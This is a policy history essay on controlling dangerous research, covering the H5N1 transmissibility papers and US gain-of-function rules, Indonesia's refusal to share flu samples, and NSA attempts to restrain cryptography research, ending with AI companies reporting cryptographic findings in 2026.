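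*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government held up Fouchier's, treating the manuscript as technology under European export controls meant to stop the spread of weapons. Sending it to *Science* in Washington therefore required an export licence. Fouchier applied under protest, the government granted the licence in late April, and the paper appeared in June. Erasmus Medical Center still challenged the licence requirement in court. The rules exempt basic scientific research, but in 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, partly because the work had a practical aim. The ruling was awkward for flu researchers, whose main argument for doing the experiments was their practical benefit. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

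### Why selective sharing failed

The board officially attributed its reversal to changes in the papers and the evidence. One member, the geneticist Kenneth Berns, gave Holtcamp another reason, which was that the board had learned there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". The two explanations are compatible. Even the members who voted for publication wrote that the papers still raised dual-use concerns, and the whole board called for a secure way to share such results.

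Such a system needs somebody to decide who qualifies. Berns (2014) observed in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* that no authority was both able and willing to do this, because one laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international. An American agency could have vetted American scientists fairly easily. But many of the people with the best claim to the details worked in health laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating, and some of those governments would have resented applying to Washington. The board worried that redaction would make the United States appear to be withholding something useful to public health, which could damage the cooperation that flu monitoring depends on.

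Better administration would not remove another difficulty. If the details were useful for monitoring, many laboratories needed them, and a secret held by hundreds of laboratories is unlikely to last. The secret was easier to keep if only a handful of people needed the details, but then the public health case for the research was weaker.

Berns pointed out that authors could also get around a cautious journal by submitting their manuscript to others until one published it in full. Holtcamp cites a survey in which only 7.7 per cent of 155 responding life science journals had a written policy on dual-use papers.

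Full classification would have been simpler, but American officials could not have applied it to the Dutch group's work. As Ron Atlas, a biologist at the University of Louisville, put it, "they can't classify foreign research". The Dutch licence shows that a national government can still obstruct publication within its own territory. But it did not solve the problem of how to share the research selectively, because the government could only approve or block the whole text.

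### Who was entitled to judge

Supporters of publication argued that laboratories could recognize a dangerous strain earlier by comparing viruses from birds, pigs and people with the altered ones. They said governments might also choose better strains for their vaccine stockpiles. The six dissenting board members doubted that these benefits would come soon. They argued that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that watching for the laboratory changes could then distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread.

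The risk of misuse was equally uncertain. The social scientist Jonathan Suk and his colleagues argued that governments should pay more attention to simple attacks, which require much less skill. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon made 751 people ill by putting *Salmonella* on salad bars, whereas the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons and failed. These cases suggest that most terrorists would need more than a published method, though they are weaker evidence of what a state could do with one.

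Secrecy does little to prevent accidents. Withholding the methods might deter other laboratories from repeating the work, but it would not make the original laboratories safer. For someone mainly worried about accidents, the relevant questions are whether to do the experiment at all and under what precautions. In 2011 the security framing led people to focus on hostile readers, and therefore on censorship, more than on whether the experiments should have been done. Misalignment is like a laboratory accident in that it can do harm without a hostile reader.

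Richard Ebright, who had organized the 2005 letter against NIH's biodefence spending, thought that nobody should have done the experiments. He wanted the public and policymakers to oversee pathogen researchers, who he said would "disregard the public interest" if "left to their own devices." The bioethicist Michael Selgelid argued more mildly that scientists usually lack the training to assess security risks. Researchers had published a study of an unusually lethal mousepox virus, for example, without access to classified information about the spread of smallpox, though the same technique might apply to smallpox.

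The NSABB was meant to fill this gap. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting seats for experts in fields such as microbiology, public health, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing, with 15 federal agencies and departments attending without a vote. Members held security clearances at the "Secret" level. But it was an American board advising the US government, and countries with H5N1 outbreaks had no vote.

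The Geneva meeting included people from 11 countries but had a different bias. WHO invited people who were directly involved in the two studies or knew about them, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2012), and the studies' authors were there to explain their results. Unsurprisingly, this group favoured publishing. Neither body gave a say to the general public, who would bear most of the risk from a pandemic. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the NSABB, compared the dispute to the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and quarrel over what it is.

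### From reviewing papers to controlling grants

The dispute showed that the United States had no general policy on creating viruses that could cause a pandemic, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The government then issued a series of rules, many of them about *gain-of-function* research. In its broad sense, the term means research that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of this research is harmless, so the term has caused constant confusion.

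| Date | Measure | Research it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use policy | Work with 15 listed microbes and toxins that could have any of seven effects | Funding agency weighs risks and benefits |
| February 2013 | HHS framework for H5N1 | Work expected to make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air | HHS review against seven criteria |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No funding without a waiver |
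| December 2017 | HHS framework for enhanced pathogens | Enhancements likely to produce a highly transmissible and virulent human pathogen | HHS review based on eight criteria |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, with wider coverage | Special review before funding |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Any biological agent, if the work has one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | Ban on federal funding |

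The 2013 framework included the criterion that Epstein considers most important. Under this "No Blue Sky" principle, as he calls it, scientists could create a virus only if it could also arise in nature. Otherwise the research would protect people from a disease they would probably encounter only if it escaped from the laboratory. The framework also required researchers to expect to share their results broadly. The White House guidance behind the 2017 framework instead asked that results be "responsibly communicated", which left room to withhold some.

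Laboratory accidents, rather than security concerns, were the immediate reason for the 2014 pause. That year the CDC may have exposed about 80 workers to live anthrax, and one of its laboratories sent out a mild flu culture contaminated with H5N1. Staff on the NIH campus also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they made assurances about laboratory safety less convincing. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group demanded a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens, pending a proper risk assessment. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and that researchers could do it safely.

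HHS ended the pause for its own grants in 2017 by adopting the new framework, which exempted surveillance and vaccine production. No other department adopted an equivalent, so the pause remained in force for them. The reviews took place largely in secret, a complaint that Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times.

The 2024 policy was a response to COVID-19 and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave it an A minus for clarity. But the government still would not publish details of the risky projects it assessed, and he told Zimmer and Mueller (2024), "The transparency is far from transparent." Epstein mainly criticizes the policy for dropping the No Blue Sky principle.

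### What the rules stopped

The rules directly stopped few projects before 2025. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later made exceptions for ten. Under the 2017 framework, HHS reviewed four proposals, according to Epstein. The pause had frozen two of them, and HHS approved both with changes. The others arrived in 2019 and 2024.

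Four proposals in more than six years could mean that the rules deterred scientists, that the definition was narrow, or that officials rarely recognized projects that met it. The field is also very small. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports the virologist Michael Imperiale's estimate that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do gain-of-function research of concern, with a handful in the United States. Nobody appears to have counted the experiments that scientists considered but never proposed, where a deterrent effect would be largest.

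Early screening also suggested that careful rules need not affect many people. Reviewers of 3,444 NIH progress summaries from 2009 flagged 2.9 per cent as having dual-use potential. A separate initial screening of 734 research registrations flagged 1.6 per cent as possibly of serious concern, but closer review found none whose results anyone could readily use to harm the public.

The number of affected projects rose after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was in place. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, as 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that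 some of the halted antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen.

The replacement came more than 14 months later, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Its seven forbidden outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, closely match the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Those effects led to a review of work on 15 agents in 2012, but they can now lead to a ban on work with any microbe, provided that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". This vague condition is the main limit on the ban.

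Projects that might meet the definition go to a single federal review body, whose experts will include specialists in law enforcement and national security. Intelligence and defence agencies will be able to give it information. Researchers must certify in writing whether their proposals are risky, and they can lose federal life science funding for up to five years if they fail to report forbidden work. The government will not fund life science research in countries of concern, or by listed institutions and individuals outside the United States.

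The policy is surprisingly mild on publication. Journal editors "could consider" stricter review of sensitive manuscripts, and a funded project's safety plan may include limits on sharing information. In 2012 the NSABB called a system for giving details to selected readers critical, but the policy does not create one.

The policy describes the targeted research as posing the "greatest risk to our Nation's security", but security language alone probably does not explain the change. COVID-19 had made laboratory accidents a major political issue, and the Biden administration had already tightened the rules. The move from review to prohibition also followed a change of government. The security framing may better explain the emphasis on foreign partners, since safety concerns apply to American experiments too.

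Lipsitch, who had cautiously supported the 2025 order, said the new policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who had been fairly positive about the 2024 rules, thought the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology's strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safe facilities and training instead of a ban. These are predictions, since the policy is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

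Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions. The suspensions continue until both exist, and in September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged work as paused. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers think conflicts with the network's purpose. The 2017 framework had exempted surveillance from its extra reviews.

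## Indonesia's refusal to share flu virus samples

Indonesia's government stopped sending H5N1 samples to the laboratories that track influenza for WHO in December 2006, five years before American advisers tried to keep the H5N1 methods from most readers. It demanded a say in what happened to the samples. Indonesia had reported more human cases and deaths than any other country, so scientists could not follow the virus properly without its help.

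### Where the samples went

Flu viruses change constantly, and a vaccine against an old strain may not work against a new one. For half a century, countries had therefore pooled their viruses through a network that WHO coordinated. National laboratories sent patient samples to WHO's collaborating centres, most of them in rich countries. The centres compared each virus with earlier ones to see whether it was becoming more dangerous or more resistant to drugs. They also prepared versions that grow well enough for vaccine production and gave them free to manufacturers, who sold the resulting vaccines.

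Countries followed this arrangement out of habit. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) explains that no treaty obliged them to send samples. WHO's 2005 guidelines said that samples should not leave the network without the consent of the country they came from, but the centres passed Indonesia's samples to drug companies without its consent.

### Why Indonesia stopped

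Siti Fadilah Supari, the Indonesian health minister, traced her distrust to 2005, when the first Indonesians fell ill with H5N1. By her account, she found money for the antiviral drug Tamiflu but could not buy any, because rich countries with no human cases had bought up the stock. Australia and Thailand shared some of theirs. In 2006 an Australian journalist told her that a company in Australia was developing a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had sent to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that there were patent applications on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses and that nobody had asked the countries of origin. Companies then offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, which the government said it could not afford for more than 220 million people.

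Money alone would not have solved the problem. Most of the world's vaccine factories were in Australia, Europe, Japan and North America. In 2009 the consultancy Oliver Wyman estimated that manufacturers could produce 2.5 billion doses in the first year of an H5N1 pandemic and would need four years to meet world demand. Countries with their own factories or advance contracts would get doses first.

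Elbe (2010), in *Haggling over viruses*, argues that treating H5N1 as a security threat helped to cause the dispute. In 2005 two US senators, one of them Barack Obama, warned in the New York Times that bird flu could destabilize Southeast Asia, and Britain's emergency planners compared it to terrorism. This alarm had benefits, including 2.7 billion dollars in pledges for pandemic preparations. But it also made governments compete for drugs and vaccines, which poor countries were bound to lose out on, and it made Indonesia's viruses valuable. The Indonesian strain was more virulent than others, so a vaccine based on it was especially desirable. Supari wrote that this news made her happy because it meant "bargaining power!"

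The first part of Elbe's argument is hard to separate from the vaccine shortage itself, because health ministries would have wanted a vaccine against such a deadly virus however politicians described it. Fear also cannot explain why only Indonesia formally refused to share samples, while countries that backed it, such as Thailand, did not.

Domestic politics probably explains part of Indonesia's refusal. Indonesian officials whom the researcher Paul Forster interviewed in 2008 disagreed about Supari's motives. Some thought she wanted to distract people from other failures, and others noted that standing up to the West was popular. *Avian influenza, 'viral sovereignty', and the politics of health security in Indonesia* (2014) stresses that governments in the region invoke sovereignty selectively, so a general attachment to it does not explain this decision. Curley and Herington (2011), in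 *The securitisation of avian influenza*, also use domestic politics to explain how Indonesia and Vietnam handled the disease. Elbe accepts that the refusal had several causes and presents the security framing as one that others had overlooked.

### The duty to share

Western officials responded to Indonesia in terms of global health security, the idea that an outbreak anywhere endangers everyone. In May 2007 the US delegation told the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, that withholding flu viruses "greatly threatens global public health" and that all nations had a responsibility to share them "without preconditions". Richard Holbrooke, who had brought AIDS before the Security Council, co-wrote a newspaper article headlined "'Sovereignty' that risks global health". *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, which took Indonesia's grievance seriously,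 still called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous for global public health".

This was macrosecuritization on behalf of humanity, and it made Indonesia, the country with the most deaths from H5N1, appear to be a source of danger to others.

The appeal to common danger implied that everybody had to contribute, but the only contribution it specified was virus samples. Countries that supplied them had to rely on goodwill for vaccines. Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, accepted that access to vaccines was a legitimate concern but refused to link it to samples. "World health should not be the subject of barter," he wrote. Elbe observes that free sharing also suited the United States, which could make vaccines but needed other countries' viruses to do so.

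It was doubtful whether international law even required countries to share samples. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, argued that countries withholding bird flu viruses would breach the International Health Regulations, a treaty on outbreaks whose revised version took effect in June 2007. But the regulations require governments to give WHO "public health information" and do not expressly require them to send samples. Fidler notes that samples could count as part of the detailed information WHO needs to assess an outbreak, or "information" could have its ordinary meaning of facts and knowledge. The second reading fits the text better, and an early draft had listed information and samples separately, in a clause on suspected deliberate releases that the negotiators later dropped.

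Supari also used security language, accusing the United States of sending Indonesian samples to the Los Alamos laboratory to develop biological weapons. Elbe calls this charge outlandish. The accusation made her reasonable complaint about vaccines easier to dismiss.

### Who owns a virus

Indonesia based its claim to ownership on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty under which governments control access to the genetic resources in their territory and can set terms for their use. Developing countries had wanted such rules because foreign companies were profiting from their plants and other organisms without paying. The convention's definition of genetic material includes microbes, so it appears to cover flu viruses. The idea that a state owns the viruses within its borders became known as *viral sovereignty*.

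Fidler objects that the convention protects resources that people have conserved or cultivated. H5N1 had invaded Indonesia, and the government wanted to get rid of it. The virus was useful to humanity only if laboratories shared it widely. The convention's members had also discussed bird flu as a threat to wildlife rather than as a resource.

These are good arguments about the purpose of the convention, but they do not show that anyone else had a better claim. If Indonesia deserved nothing because it had not created the virus, it is unclear why a company should have received the virus free and then patented a modified version. Fidler acknowledges that the legal dispute may have mattered less than Indonesia's possession of the samples, which meant that the people who needed them had to bargain.

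### The bargain of 2011

In February 2007, WHO offered Indonesia a better laboratory and as much vaccine as it needed. Supari declined because she did not want the country to depend on charity. She demanded a general rule giving countries that supplied viruses a right to share in the benefits.

The World Health Assembly partly accepted her position that May. It called for the timely sharing of viruses, recognized states' sovereign right over their biological resources, and ordered negotiations on a fairer system. In September Indonesia sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali without giving up its position. Talks were still under way in 2009 when a new H1N1 flu virus spread around the world, and *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes how the dispute over vaccines resumed. States did not reach agreement until May 2011, with WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework*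 (2011), which puts the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing".

| Party | Main commitment | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Send samples of potential pandemic flu viruses to a WHO laboratory of their choice and consent to onward transfer | They "should" do so, as far as feasible |
| Laboratories in the network | Record where samples go, seek no patents on them, and involve scientists from the supplying country | A standard agreement that comes with WHO recognition |
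| Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs that receive samples | Choose at least two of six options, such as donating 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it or reserving 10% at affordable prices | A contract with WHO, which may set the share between 5% and 20% |
| All manufacturers that use the network | Together pay half its running costs, or about $28 million a year at 2010 prices | An annual payment from 2012 |
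| WHO | Keep an initial stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, two-thirds of it for developing countries once a pandemic begins | Depends on donations or other funding |

The contracts with companies are the strongest part, because unresolved disputes go to binding arbitration. But the amount of vaccine is modest. If every manufacturer had donated 10 per cent of the 2.5 billion doses that Oliver Wyman estimated, WHO would have received 250 million in the first year of a pandemic, or roughly one for each Indonesian.

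Supplying countries also gained a role in supervising the system. An advisory group of 18 people, from three countries in each of WHO's six regions, monitors the framework and recommends how to spend the companies' money. Its members must fairly represent countries with cases and balance developed and developing countries. The group may consult drug companies, but they have no seats. These rights did not extend to research outside the network. Seven months later, American advisers were deciding who should read about the altered H5N1 viruses, although Fouchier's group had started from an Indonesian strain.

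In *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos calls the framework the world's "first and only functioning" system of its kind and reports that it has paid for work on laboratories, planning and other preparations in 86 countries. She has reason to praise it because she heads its secretariat, but the payments are real. The vaccine commitments remain untested because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011.

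The negotiators left two large gaps in the framework. It covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and they postponed the question of genetic sequences. A company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence may never need to request a sample or sign the contract that comes with it.

### The quarrel over the Pandemic Agreement

The same issues arose again, for a much wider range of microbes, in the Pandemic Agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. Member states could not agree on how to share pathogens and the benefits from them, so they left the details to an annex. This dispute is delaying the entire treaty because governments cannot sign it until the Assembly has adopted the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

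Negotiations on the annex began in July 2025, missed their May 2026 deadline and were extended by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two models that negotiators discussed in July 2025. The African countries propose a federated system, in which supplying countries would keep control of samples and raw data, and users would accept binding terms before getting access. The European Union's hybrid model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer more than one way to gain access. Both include binding contracts, and permanent identifiers for tracing a sample and any sequence derived from it.

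The main disagreement is about when a user's obligations begin. In December 2025, more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would tie access to benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that imposing full terms on early research would slow it, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly all the regional blocs still called for contracts when talks resumed in September.

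When the next round opened on 2 November, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that "a pathogen threat anywhere can become a threat everywhere". He also asked for a system "that delivers equity", which was more than the US delegation had offered in 2007. Indonesia spoke for the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes it as saying that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity". Supari had objected to charity in almost the same terms 19 years earlier.

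That round ended without an annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Negotiators have not yet agreed on which pathogens the annex will cover. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that they are still considering whether to exclude influenza viruses.

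### When withholding works

Before 2006 Indonesia supplied H5N1 samples and bore much of the risk from the virus, but it had little influence over how others used the samples. Refusing to share them gave it more influence, which years of complaints about unequal access to medicines had not done, because others urgently wanted the samples and could not easily get them elsewhere.

Few countries control access to a virus for long. In 2016 Brazilian law obstructed foreign researchers' access to Zika virus samples. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts that negotiations became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where US government scientists could easily obtain it. Nobody tried to withhold H1N1 in 2009, and doing so would have achieved little because the virus was soon almost everywhere. Supari seems to have understood this weakness. She wanted to evict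 a US Navy laboratory that she suspected of sending samples abroad, and told Indonesian researchers to stop accepting foreign donations. Governments that seek access to another country's AI models may have nothing comparable to withhold.

*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that the annex should not rely on this kind of leverage, because companies can often find another source for a pathogen, it is hard to prove which sample or sequence they used, and restrictions hinder research. Love, who works for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, proposes that governments instead impose obligations when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product. Pakistan's delegate rejected a similar argument in November, saying that the availability of a pathogen somewhere was no substitute for lawful and traceable access. The delegate said countries would share quickly when they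 could see what they got in return.

Love's proposal might well deliver more vaccine, because no company can avoid the regulator in a market where it wants to sell. But the regulators that matter most to manufacturers are in large, rich markets, so poorer countries would again depend on those markets' governments to act for them. Control over samples gives poorer countries a reason to take part in negotiations themselves.

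Withholding samples is also a dangerous way to achieve this. While Indonesia withheld its samples, scientists had incomplete information about the virus in the country where it had killed the most people, and Indonesians would probably have been among the first victims if it had begun to spread between people. That did not happen, but Supari could not have known it wouldn't when she stopped the shipments.

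## The NSA and public research on cryptography

Indonesia could bargain with its virus samples because few others had them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has tried to hold back mathematics, which is much harder to keep in one place. The agency intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, so it both breaks codes and makes them. In the late 1970s it tried to restrain university research on cryptography, but the researchers mostly went on publishing. In 2026 it reportedly asked AI companies to pause similar research, and they seem to have agreed.

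### How the monopoly ended

Until the 1970s, nearly all serious American research on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, took place inside the NSA or under contract to it. Few outsiders had a practical reason to study it until banks and companies began sending valuable data between computers. In 1975 the government published a proposed Data Encryption Standard for civilian use, which IBM had designed with advice from the NSA, and this gave academics a modern cipher to examine. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University complained that its key, the secret number used to scramble and restore a message, was too short to stop a rich government from breaking the cipher.

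With traditional ciphers, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, so somebody has to deliver it safely beforehand. Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) showed how two strangers could instead agree on a key over a line that anyone might tap. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, in which the receiver publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another secret for decrypting them. RSA relies on multiplication being easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors from the product takes longer, and nobody knew a practical way to do it for numbers hundreds of digits long.

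British government cryptographers had found the same ideas a few years earlier, and the government kept them secret until 1997. That secrecy gave Britain a lead of only a few years, because the academics could make the discovery without access to classified work.

### Export law, secrecy orders and a grant

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He warned that publishing such work, or presenting it at international meetings, might break the arms-export law, which treated ciphers as munitions. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own. MIT still stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for some months while its lawyers studied the rules. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself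 because Stanford's lawyers thought the students should not take the legal risk.

The threat was weaker than it looked. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the government could not constitutionally require scientists to get a licence before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Such a rule is a *prior restraint* (censorship in advance), which the First Amendment almost always forbids. But the opinion became widely known only in 1980, and the rules did not change.

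The NSA could also use patent law to keep cryptographic inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention, and anyone who disobeys risks up to two years in prison. In April 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders at the NSA's request to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and to a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Davida's university protested, and newspapers covered both cases. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and the other by autumn. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed Davida's order on a bureaucratic mistake.

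The NSA also tried to influence who paid for the research. In 1975 its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic science, that only the NSA had authority to support cryptography. The NSF could find no law giving the NSA that authority, but let it comment on applications. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his latest proposal, because the NSA wanted to pay for it. Adleman refused, fearing that the NSA could then classify his results. After the dispute reached the press, officials agreed that both agencies could fund such research, and the NSF supported him after all.

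The dispute over funding was arguably the most serious, because a mathematician can challenge censorship in court but has no right to a grant. As with biodefence funding after 2001, much depended on whether the funder was a civilian agency used to dealing with universities.

### Voluntary review

Inman preferred an agreement to public quarrels. In a 1979 speech, he argued that unrestricted publication could help foreign governments write better codes and expose weaknesses in American ones. He raised the possibility of legal controls but also asked for dialogue. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then convened a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel.

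In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review, in which the NSA would promptly tell authors whether anything in their manuscripts worried it. An author who disagreed could turn to a small advisory committee, most of whose members would be chosen by someone other than the agency. The committee's advice would not be binding either, so the author could still publish. Davida dissented, arguing that the government had not shown a need for any restraint.

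Counts are rough, but researchers seem to have submitted no more than a few hundred papers to the NSA during the 1980s, and the agency asked for changes to only a handful. Most of those authors apparently complied. The NSA may have made so few requests because it was restrained, because little academic work threatened it, or because the researchers most likely to cause trouble never submitted their papers.

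Two cases show how little research the arrangement could keep secret. In 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on an invention by Shamir and two colleagues in Israel, who had already lectured on it abroad. The government withdrew the order within days, reportedly with the NSA's help. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

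### The Clipper chip and the end of the export rules

By the early 1990s companies wanted to build strong encryption into telephones and software, and police feared that this would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls with Skipjack, an NSA cipher whose design was secret. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. During a call, the chip would send an extra block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that call in encrypted form. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, recover the key for the call and listen.

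Buyers had to trust that Skipjack was strong. The administration let five outside experts examine it, and they found no serious weakness, but they could not publish the design for others to check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a related device that the NSA had supplied. He found that the safeguard on the extra block of data was too weak, so a user could keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. The flaw was in the system around the cipher, but it undermined the whole scheme. The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page.

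Clipper would probably have failed even without Blaze's discovery, because civil liberties groups and the industry opposed it, foreign customers had no reason to buy telephones that the US government could tap, and the standard was voluntary. But Blaze, an outsider with one device, had found in a few months a flaw that the official reviewers had not reported. When the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics quickly broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. They did not break the full cipher, so the five experts' judgment narrowly held up.

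In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish a cipher he had written. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence. Under the same rules, the department in 1994 allowed the export of a textbook containing printed source code but not of a disk containing the same code. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeal panel agreed in May 1999, but the court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the best-known ruling that code is speech never became binding precedent in that circuit. Another appeal court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects code.

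Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. American companies could export browsers only with deliberately weakened encryption, and in 1995 a researcher in France took eight days to decrypt a message from one of these browsers. Foreign competitors had no such limit. Rules issued in January 2000 allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and allowed programmers to post source code online if they notified the government.

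### What openness gained and what it cost

The history of the Data Encryption Standard shows one harm of secrecy. Around 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published a powerful general method of analysing ciphers and found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later explained that the designers had known about the method in 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. Critics therefore spent years suspecting sabotage in a part of the cipher that was unusually strong, while designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that the method could break.

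The government chose the standard's successor through an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries publicly attacked one another's proposals. In 2000 it selected a cipher by two Belgians, and three years later it approved that cipher for top secret information. The NSA, which had once tried to keep cryptography from foreigners, now trusted a foreign design, partly because so many outsiders had failed to break it.

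The NSA's fears about its other job, intercepting communications, were also reasonable, because stronger encryption did make some of them harder to read. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about 250 million dollars a year, to weaken or get around commercial encryption, partly by influencing products and standards. The programme suggests that the agency's older methods were no longer enough. The public cannot measure what the NSA lost, because a list of the messages it failed to read would be secret.

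Outsiders could still judge the policy despite the secrecy. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. The 13 of its 16 members who had received classified briefings reported that the secret material did not change the main arguments, and that people could debate the policy reasonably without it. The NSABB members who reviewed the H5N1 papers in 2012 gave the public no comparable assurance about their classified briefing.

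### The request of 2026

The dispute returned when AI systems became good at this kind of mathematics. The first findings were public. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described results on a digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither result endangered any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to acquire this skill. Governments and companies were already replacing older systems such as RSA with *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses different mathematics to resist future quantum computers. Public testing could show which of the new systems deserved trust before everyone depended on them.

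More worrying results stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress, and that talks had been under way since the summer. The companies had not broken widely used encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

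On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum systems. The next day the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to be limited to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

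On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI responded in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly reported these to the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They neither announced nor denied a pause.

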